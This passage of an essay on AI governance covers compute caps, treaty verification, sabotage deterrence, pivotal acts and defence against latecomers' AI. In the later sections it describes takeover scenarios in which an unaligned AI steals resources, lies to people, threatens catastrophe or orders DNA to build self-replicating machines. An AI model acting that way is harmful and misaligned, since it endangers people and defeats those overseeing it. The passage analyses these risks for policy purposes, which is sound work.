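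In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (May 2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI compare four options: a light-touch approach that leaves companies mostly alone, an American national project to build superintelligence first, a standoff in which countries sabotage each other's projects, and a worldwide halt. They favour the halt, and want governments to start by building an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous AI development if they decide to.

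That November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits both the scale of training and dangerous research, while people could go on using current AI systems. The main limits on computing are:

- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips must be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor.
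- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Developers must declare training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance, so that inspectors can follow them.

The proposed ceiling is low enough that some existing models exceed it. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which is under the ceiling, but GPT-4 took around 20 times the ceiling and DeepSeek-V3 more than three times. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

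### How would anyone find and count the chips?

Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to make. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's leading AI chips, and three companies supply nearly all the fast memory they need. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips also draws about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, and needs cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images.

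*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a system of inspection based on these facts, which would work roughly as follows.

1. Countries report the chips they have, and inspectors check the reports by visiting data centres and counting. Sales records help to show what is missing.
2. Inspectors monitor the factories, so that they know about each new chip from the start.
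3. They keep track of the chips with security cameras, or with secure mechanisms built into the chips.
4. They check that the chips in large data centres are not carrying out a forbidden training run.
5. Intelligence agencies and whistle-blowers look for clusters that nobody declared.

The fourth step is technically the hardest, because serving millions of users and training a new model can use the same chips. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed one method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on. The developer would later hand over a record of the training, and inspectors would rerun small parts of the training to see whether the results matched the snapshots. Checking a large run would take a small fraction of the computing power used for the run itself.

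Companies now train AI in a few huge data centres because they have no reason to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that cheats under a ban would spread training over many scattered sites. Better methods of distributed training would make this easier, which is one reason the draft treaty also bans research that would make the agreement harder to verify.

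Sixteen H100 chips are far easier to hide than 100,000. They fit in two servers and draw about 22 kilowatts. But at a typical 40% of their peak speed, they would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

### How long would a cap last?

A cap loses force as researchers find ways to do more with less compute. If a developer's compute cannot grow, the earlier catch-up formula becomes very simple:

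Months the cap lasts = log₂(margin) × h

The margin is the compute needed for a dangerous AI, using the methods known when the cap begins, divided by the compute the cap allows. As before, the compute needed halves every h months. A margin of 1,000 is just under ten halvings, so the cap lasts about 6.6 years if h is 8, and about 20 years if limits on research raise h to 24.

| Margin | Compute needed halves every 3.6 months | Every 8 months | Every 24 months |
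|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 years | 4.4 years | 13 years |
| 1,000 | 3 years | 6.6 years | 20 years |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 8.9 years | 27 years |

Nobody knows how far MIRI's ceiling is below the computing power a dangerous AI would need. If such an AI would take 10²⁷ operations with present methods, the margin is a factor of 1,000. If 10²⁶ is enough, the margin is only a factor of 100. The ceiling would then last no longer than Yudkowsky's two years if the computing power required halves every 3.6 months, as Ho's newer estimate has it. Each year of unrestricted research before an agreement also shrinks the margin.

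Cheating shortens the time further. Suppose a dangerous AI needs 10²⁷ operations and somebody secretly runs 1,600 H100s, under 0.01% of the chips sold from 2022 to 2025. Those H100s could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, so the compute needed would have to fall only 50-fold. That would take under four years if it halved every eight months and about 11 years if it halved every 24 months.

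Better hardware also shortens the time a margin lasts. If the computing power a cheat can afford doubles every 20 months, as it has for buyers on a fixed budget, a margin of 1,000 lasts 4.7 years instead of 6.6, or nine years instead of 20 with research limits. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that a lasting halt has to cover both hardware and software, although slowing each would already gain a lot of time.

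Governments could also lower the ceiling as methods improve, as Yudkowsky proposed in *Time*. This would keep the margin constant for a while. Eventually the ceiling would fall to the level of home computers, and enforcing it would then require much more intrusive surveillance.

A cap on computing power delays both the first dangerous AI and the versions that other developers build after it, so it does not lengthen the time between them. If the compute needed to build a dangerous AI fell below the cap, thousands of organisations might become able to build one at around the same time. If governments lifted the cap early, developers could apply years of unused improvements on their large clusters, and several might reach the dangerous level within months. The delay therefore has to produce something else, such as progress on alignment or institutions able to enforce a permanent limit.

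The illustrative model gives a rough estimate of the chance that researchers would finish the work on alignment while a cap lasts. If the median estimate of the time they need is two years, a cap lasting 6.6 years gives them an 88% chance. With a median of 30 years, the chance is 7%, or 34% if limits on research extend the cap to 20 years. Under a cap, though, researchers could study only weaker models, so these figures are too high if the hardest problems first appear in stronger ones.

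### Can governments limit research on algorithms?

The most serious practical objection to a long halt is that algorithms are ideas, which anyone can think about. To address this, the draft treaty would ban research that advances towards superintelligence and establish several ways to check compliance. For example, inspectors might interview researchers, and governments could protect people who report illegal work.

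A cap on compute would slow research into new methods somewhat, even without a ban on that research. Researchers have to test new methods, and a team limited to small experiments could easily miss the kind of improvement that Gundlach and colleagues studied, which helps mainly at large scale. The team might also fail to notice that a promising idea stops working in a larger model. Companies would also have less reason to pay for research they couldn't use. Many of the best researchers work for a few well-known firms, so governments would know which firms to regulate first.

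Governments have restricted ideas before. Since 1946, American law has treated nuclear weapon design information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone outside the government. The law has stopped people from publishing bomb designs at conferences and building careers on them, though it has not kept every secret. A ban that only ended open publication and large research budgets might slow progress by a factor of three, which is all the 20-year figure requires.

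AI now does some of the research, which makes the treaty harder to enforce. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to hold GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, so a small group could use it as a research assistant without owning a cluster that the treaty covers. If AIs become good at inventing new methods before an agreement, a ban on human research would miss a growing share of the work, and inspectors would have to watch how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones.

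### What nuclear weapons suggest

Other dangerous technologies have often spread more slowly than AI models do. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists the years countries acquired several strategically important technologies. The table gives the dates of the first tests or launches for four of them and compares them with the prediction in item 4 of five followers within two years.

| Technology | First country | Second country | Followers within two years | Time until there were five followers |
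|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 0 | over 20 years |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955, depending on which test counts | 0 or 1 | over 40 years |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 1 | 14 years |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 | not yet |

Item 4 would have failed for every one of these. But the second country sometimes caught up very quickly, and spies helped the Soviet Union do so with the fission bomb.

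People at the time expected nuclear weapons to spread much further than they have. President Kennedy said in March 1963 that he was haunted by the thought of 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today. Many more countries could build a bomb. Japan has the materials and the engineers, Sweden gave up its programme, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon theirs. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. A treaty, inspections, alliances and threats helped to keep the number of nuclear powers far below the number of countries with the ability. Item 4 moves quickly from what actors are able to do to what one of them will do, but many countries able to build nuclear weapons have gone decades without doing so.

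The comparison with nuclear weapons makes AI look easier to control than it is. A bomb still needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as it did in 1945, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability may fall a thousandfold within a few years. Nuclear bombs earn no money, but AI companies expect enormous profits on the way to a dangerous system. The non-proliferation treaty let five countries keep their weapons, whereas a halt to AI development would also have to bind whoever is ahead. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, but even one exception could defeat the purpose of an AI halt if a single unaligned superintelligence kills everyone.

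A reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that nuclear weapons are easier to monitor than improvements to algorithms, because the shaking from a nuclear test can be detected on the other side of the world. Another replied that governments need only stop people from spreading an improved algorithm or running it on a large cluster, both of which are harder to hide than a programmer's work.

AI is easier to restrict than nuclear weapons in one respect, because many countries have uranium but very few companies can make advanced chips. The leaders in AI also have a selfish reason to obey a halt if they believe the danger is real, since their own superintelligence would kill them as surely as a rival's. Countries did not have this reason to stop building nuclear weapons in 1945, because none feared that its own bomb would escape its control and attack it.

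### Would governments agree?

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022) that people had dismissed a slowdown too quickly. She found it odd to call a slowdown too ambitious while planning to build a godlike machine and have it save the world. She argued that societies often hold back technologies that somebody would find valuable, such as human cloning, gene drives (which spread a chosen gene through a wild population) and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. In most of these cases, researchers and officials held back because they thought the work was a bad idea or expected trouble if they went ahead, even without a world government or perfect enforcement.

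Grace also rejects the assumption that AI must be an arms race. In an arms race, each side is better off building the weapon whatever the other does. But if AI is likely to kill whoever builds it, racing may be a mistake even for someone who cares only about winning. Slowing down would therefore require less self-sacrifice than people assume, and much of the work is persuading developers and governments that the danger is real.

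Her examples are weaker evidence about a technology as profitable as AI, since nobody has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on gene drives, for instance. Her argument from self-interest also fails for someone who puts the risk at 5% and expects a huge reward for being first. But she does answer the common claim that a slowdown is impossible in principle. Partial measures would also have some value. A law that delayed every American developer by a year wouldn't remove the deadline, but it could leave more time to negotiate with China.

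Christiano made a related case in June 2022, in his reply to *AGI Ruin*. Many of Yudkowsky's pivotal acts involve a company gaining enough power to dictate to every government and using it to impose a fairly limited policy, such as restricting powerful computers. Christiano thought governments would rightly see such a company as a threat to their existence and respond forcefully. He conceded that achieving the same policy through ordinary politics would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he thought its chances were much better than Yudkowsky's estimate of humanity's odds of survival. He argued that anyone who prefers to rely on the company has to be extremely confident that politics will fail. MIRI's later campaign for a halt suggests that it came to find the political route less hopeless than the technical one.

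By late 2026 there was more support for a slowdown than in 2022, but little of it came from the White House. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a statement in July asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The administration's priority was still to outpace China. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently. The United States and China had agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a much smaller step than letting inspectors into each other's data centres.

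The AI Futures Project's Plan A depends on that kind of cooperation. Semafor's *View* compares it to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. The comparison may be reasonable as a forecast, but Plan A is a recommendation, and its supporters mostly agree that it is unlikely to happen. A serious accident could change what governments will accept, as the Cuban missile crisis did, with the first test ban treaty following within a year.

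### Could threats of sabotage do the job?

Countries might restrain each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that a form of this restraint already exists, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seems close to building a superintelligence that it could use to dominate the others, or might lose control of, its rivals will sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and cyberattacks on training runs, and could go as far as bombing data centres. The threat of sabotage should deter every state from rushing to build superintelligence.

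The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens, and both sides can see a missile launch. Here the rival has to act before the superintelligence exists, so it must know how close the other side is. David Abecassis of MIRI, who later helped to write the draft treaty, argued that states would need a clear red line, a reliable way to see when someone crossed it, and enough time to respond. A takeoff lasting a few months might not leave that time. The forecaster Peter Wildeford doubted that sabotage would work well enough, or that the signs would be clear enough, for the threat to keep the peace. Hendrycks has replied that states often deter each other without perfect information, and that the alternatives look worse.

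Past attacks on nuclear programmes have caused limited delays. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, and Iran replaced them within months. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger and more secret nuclear programme. An AI project would have similar reasons to disperse and hide, and it could keep copies of its weights in several places.

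Threats like these might still help enforce an agreement, or give two rivals a reason to sign one. They work best against a big state project with big data centres. As the compute needed for a dangerous AI falls, there will be less to detect and bomb, and the builder may be a company or a small group in a country that nobody is monitoring.

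## Could latecomers be made less dangerous without being stopped?

Even if nobody can stop every latecomer from building a dangerous AI, people might be able to limit the damage it does. Yudkowsky's step from "others will follow" to "somebody must stop them" assumes that one unaligned AI would destroy the world however well everyone else had prepared. If aligned AIs or ordinary precautions could contain it, a short window would be less frightening.

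In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*, Christiano calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He argues that aligned AIs could greatly reduce the risk without any single decisive act. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively.

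Free energy here means opportunities that nobody has taken yet, such as computers with unrepaired flaws or easy ways to make money. A rogue AI could exploit these to gain power quickly. If millions of aligned AIs had already spent a year repairing the computers and making the money, a rogue AI would have fewer opportunities left to exploit.

Better alignment methods would help followers who want a safe AI but can't make one, and a good demonstration might frighten a careless follower into taking care. Only using up the free energy would protect people from a follower who ignored both. In a talk on existential risk, Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about technology, argues that the basic danger is the power superintelligence gives people, whether or not it escapes their control (Nielsen 2025). An AI that obeys a follower who wants to build a plague is perfectly aligned with that follower,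 so sharing alignment methods wouldn't help.

Christiano agrees with much of Yudkowsky's pessimism, and thinks people would have very little chance of keeping control if incredibly powerful unaligned AIs were running on a server farm. But he expects weaker AIs to have changed the world by then, and to be able to speed up alignment research before any AI is catastrophically dangerous. He also thinks people can check an AI's proposals much more easily than they could invent them. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, since AI assistants probably sped up research but were still poor at open-ended work.

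### Who should do the stopping?

Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher, criticised the pivotal act on different grounds two months before Christiano did. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he agrees that if the world let every AGI project continue, one of them would probably build an AGI that causes human extinction. But he denies that the first company with a safe AGI should use it to destroy its competitors' hardware. He argues that such a company will probably develop other surprising abilities before it reaches AGI. It can show these to influential outsiders who hadn't believed they were possible, and the outsiders can help regulate everybody.

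Critch also thinks the plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out. A company that intended to sabotage its rivals would need staff who could tolerate that, and other institutions would not want to work with it. As the company grew, employees who questioned the plan would make their colleagues suspicious. If the company got a powerful AI, it would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves. Those competitors would probably hear of the plan from departing staff, fear for their safety and take more risks to get ahead, which could shorten the window the plan was meant to address.

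Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to shut down a runaway AI by disabling computers without hurting people, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, and keep them for emergencies. But he doesn't want AGI companies planning this. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he proposes that many people and institutions change humanity's course together. This would take more coordination than a single act but might involve less extreme risks.

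One commenter replied that supporters of pivotal acts aren't making a logical mistake, but are just more pessimistic about persuading the United Nations, or anyone else, to do the job. Another suggested that a plan with less technical power needs more political skill, and vice versa. If so, a fairly weak AI might be enough for a group supported by several governments.

The American government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 gives Critch some support, since it suggests that officials respond to demonstrations. But Anthropic disputed the evidence, and a government that reacts quickly to weak evidence could make matters worse.

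### Why attack may be easier than defence

Critch and Christiano both hope that careful people, with help from AI, can keep careless developers in check. Perhaps the strongest reply is *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. He argued that attack may be easier than defence, and that law and caution restrain careful actors. A single bad AI might then defeat a world full of well-behaved ones.

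A defender has to secure many weak points, while an attacker needs to find only one. Barten and Martin (2025) call this the "many-to-one" problem in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*. They think that if defensive AI could overcome it in the areas that matter most, the world would depend less on measures that are hard to coordinate, such as pauses.

Breaking the rules also gives an AI more options. Max Ra, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, quotes an earlier essay by Byrnes that lists several. An out-of-control AGI can steal resources, manipulate people with lies, and cause wars, pandemics and blackouts, and it doesn't have to coordinate many people who want different things. Defenders usually need permission. If a company's AI discovers that a hospital's network is insecure, the company can't legally break in and fix it, so it has to persuade the hospital, which may be slow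 to act. A careful company will also hesitate to give its own AI sweeping powers to act without asking first, because it can't be sure that AI is aligned either.

Commenters on Critch's essay also discussed blackmail. An AI that doesn't care whether people survive could threaten a catastrophe unless it got its way. One commenter answered that an aligned AI could commit in advance never to give in, which would make threats pointless. This might work between two AIs that understand each other well, but frightened governments would find it harder to keep such a commitment.

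History gives some grounds for hope. Destroying a building is much easier than putting one up, yet decent people have kept dangerous people mostly in check for thousands of years, largely because they outnumber them and have more resources. Aligned AIs might have the same advantage. But societies have survived many failures to stop dangerous people, and no criminal has ever been able to kill everyone.

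The more latecomers there are, the more reliable the defence has to be. Suppose each latecomer eventually runs one unaligned AI, and defenders have the same independent chance of containing each AI. The table shows the chance that defenders contain all of them.

| Chance of containing each AI | 5 latecomers | 20 latecomers | 100 latecomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
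| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

A defence that is good enough against Yudkowsky's five followers could therefore fail as more followers appear. Defenders would do better than the table suggests if they learned from each attack, or if aligned AIs kept improving, since later followers would then be weaker by comparison.

If defenders can't become that reliable, someone still has to limit the number of latecomers. The hope in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* is that whoever first has an aligned AGI will declare a worldwide moratorium on building others, share the benefits to win over other governments, and use the AGI to enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible. The post lists Byrnes among those who have reached similar conclusions. Its plan is more diplomatic than burning all GPUs, but it still relies on an AGI to stop everyone else.

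### Racing through a minefield

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took a position between these views in 2022. He compared AI development to a race through a minefield, in which everyone wants to be ahead but one mine could kill them all. Cautious developers have to move fast enough that nobody else's AI can overpower them, but slowly enough that they don't cause a disaster themselves.

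Karnofsky hopes that at any given time the cautious developers will together be able to "contain" the incautious ones. This could mean preventing an incautious developer from deploying a misaligned AI, or keeping the AI from causing a catastrophe once it is running. He agrees with Yudkowsky that somebody may have to stop certain projects, but he doesn't rely on one company doing it all at once.

He suggests that cautious developers could work on alignment, test for danger and show others what they find, make deals with rivals to avoid a race, protect their models from thieves, and help governments watch for reckless projects. He also suggests that they deploy an AI quickly once they are confident it is safe, because safe AIs in wide use would hinder a dangerous one, for example by repairing security flaws and competing with it for money and allies, much as in Christiano's account of free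 energy.

Some of these measures conflict. A public demonstration of what an AI can do may frighten a careless developer or show it what to aim for. Karnofsky also warns that companies have little commercial reason to do much of this, because an AI can be safe enough to sell long before it is safe enough to trust with the world. He would find the situation nerve-wracking even if making an AI safe took only 10% more effort, because many developers might not bother.

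### Which AIs could the defenders trust?

A leader that can't align its strongest AI has to defend itself with older or more limited ones, so the AIs it can use may be weaker than a careless follower's.

A longer window between the leader and its followers could let defenders win where they would otherwise lose, even if nobody had fully solved alignment. Suppose careful developers can trust only AIs that are about as capable as their best models from a year earlier. If a follower builds a dangerous AI six months after the leader reaches the same level, the defenders' trusted AIs are still six months of progress behind it. If the follower takes two years and the leader keeps developing, the trusted AIs are a year ahead.

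The leader has far more computing power than most followers, so it might make up for having weaker AIs by running more of them. It is hard to say whether a thousand trustworthy AIs could contain one cleverer than any of them. That probably depends on how much cleverer it is and whether the defenders know it exists.

If progress is as gradual as Christiano expects, researchers may be able to keep the trusted AIs nearly as capable as the best ones. But if Yudkowsky is right that alignment methods will fail once AIs become dangerous, the defenders might have almost nothing useful to deploy when the first follower arrives.

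### Using the lag to prepare

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, argues that society should use the lag between leaders and followers to prepare. In her 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she calls this lag an "adaptation buffer", a limited period when people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can still put defences in place.

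Toner was responding mainly to *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists by controlling chips, securing models and building in safeguards. She thinks this could work for a while but not indefinitely, because any fixed ability gets cheaper to reproduce over time. As an analogy, she imagines engineers needing less and less uranium to make a nuclear weapon. At first, inspectors could watch the big enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

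The buffer starts when people can clearly foresee an ability and ends when it becomes widely available. Forecasting the danger earlier or delaying the spread of dangerous models would therefore lengthen it. If forecasters give a year's notice before the first model has the ability, and followers take another five months to catch up, the buffer is 17 months. Doubling the lag would add five months, while a second year's notice would add twelve. Since the measured lags are so short, better forecasts may add more time than tighter controls.

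People also have to use that time, and many useful precautions don't involve AI. For biological threats, Toner mentions stockpiles of protective equipment, screening of DNA orders, and drugs that work against many viruses. For cyberattacks, she suggests training the companies that run critical infrastructure and planning how the economy would recover. She offers these as a sketch, not as expert recommendations. In 2026, defenders used their head start with hacking tools to find thousands of flaws, but users were often slow to install the fixes.

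Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had made a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI ability once it has spread to a given extent. They argue that as the number of developers grows, controlling what gets built becomes less practical and adaptation matters more. Yudkowsky describes this situation in item 4.

Toner limits her argument to misuse by people. She says she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against AIs smarter than us, because nobody has experience with that problem. She also doubts that the buffer would be enough if AI advanced so quickly that several new threats arrived within a few years.

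Some of the preparations would also help against a rogue AI. Good masks and fast vaccine production protect people from a new virus whoever designed it. But a superintelligence could look for a method that nobody had prepared for. Forecasters may agree that AI will soon help novices make known pathogens, but they disagree about AI takeover, so there is less political support for expensive precautions against it.

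### Does slow adoption protect anyone?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society slowly even if its abilities improve fast. They compare it to electricity. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations then have to learn to use them. Each stage has its own speed limits, so the two expect the biggest economic effects to take decades.

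*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up published that September, adds that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI itself, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. One example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although everybody knows how much the delay costs. Better software won't by itself get an agency to replace its equipment.

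Kapoor and Narayanan restated this view with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to be transformative and its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the transformation will happen only as fast as people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but testing the drugs on patients still takes years. They want institutions to reform so that they can cope with AI, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against its risks. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. This is close to Yudkowsky's claim about proliferation, but they draw almost the opposite conclusion from it.

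Slow adoption might weaken latecomers a little. A latecomer with fewer customers earns less and can buy fewer chips, which might delay it by a few months. Slow adoption would also leave fewer automated factories and robots for a rogue AI to take over.

A reckless developer's AI could be dangerous even if the public never adopts it. Graylin and Rosenwasser warn that some of the most serious future risks may come from AI that companies use internally. Christiano thinks that if people used AIs only for research, an AI takeover would come less than a year later than it would in a world full of armed robots.

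In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt AI. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on how well society prepares. Slow adoption can also hurt defenders, because schools, hospitals and small government agencies may be the last to get AI tools that could protect them.

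Kapoor and Narayanan find some reassurance in the history of cybersecurity. For years, anyone has been able to download fuzzers, programs that find flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers are far better at this than an unaided person, yet they mostly helped defenders, who knew their own systems better and could test them more deeply. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were rough, and that teenagers once knocked major shopping sites offline. They think restricting access to AI can buy a few months at most. A society that relied on restrictions alone would be badly exposed if someone found a much cheaper way to train models.

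They disagree with Yudkowsky mainly about superintelligence, which they consider either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They also think people can control advanced AI without aligning it, using methods that aren't especially difficult. If they are right, the deadline matters much less, because followers would never build the superintelligence he fears. But if superintelligence is possible, even good control methods would protect people only from the AI of developers who used them.

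### What would a latecomer's AI need from other people?

A newly built AI depends on people for electricity, repairs and new chips. It would need its own way to act on the physical world before it could kill everyone and survive. If it needed help from many people, defenders would have more chances to notice and refuse.

Kapoor and Narayanan apply this argument to biological weapons. An attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from instructions, and governments can intervene at each stage. They can screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to try to get around the controls.

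Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would need very little help. In *AGI Ruin*, he imagines one that emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then persuades or bribes someone to mix the results without knowing what they are for. The mixture builds tiny machines, which build more capable ones. Screening might block a sequence that resembles a known virus, but it could easily miss a harmless-looking part of something new. Nobody knows whether such machines are possible, or whether even a superintelligence could design them without years of experiments, which would give defenders time and something to look for.

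Karnofsky argues that AIs might not need such inventions. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he considers AIs only about as capable as people and worries that they could outnumber us and control more resources than we do. That route depends much more on adoption, because the AIs would need many chips and people willing to employ them. A latecomer with a small data centre could run relatively few copies, so it would have to rent or steal more computing power, perhaps in competition with aligned AIs that already had most of it.

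Better defences would help most against a latecomer whose AI was only moderately superhuman and had to earn money, recruit helpers and buy equipment, and least against one whose AI could get from running on a server to having a decisive weapon in a few unnoticed steps. A latecomer that arrived a few years later would also find more robots and automated factories to take over, so the extra time would make the world safer only if defences improved faster than people handed over control of machines.
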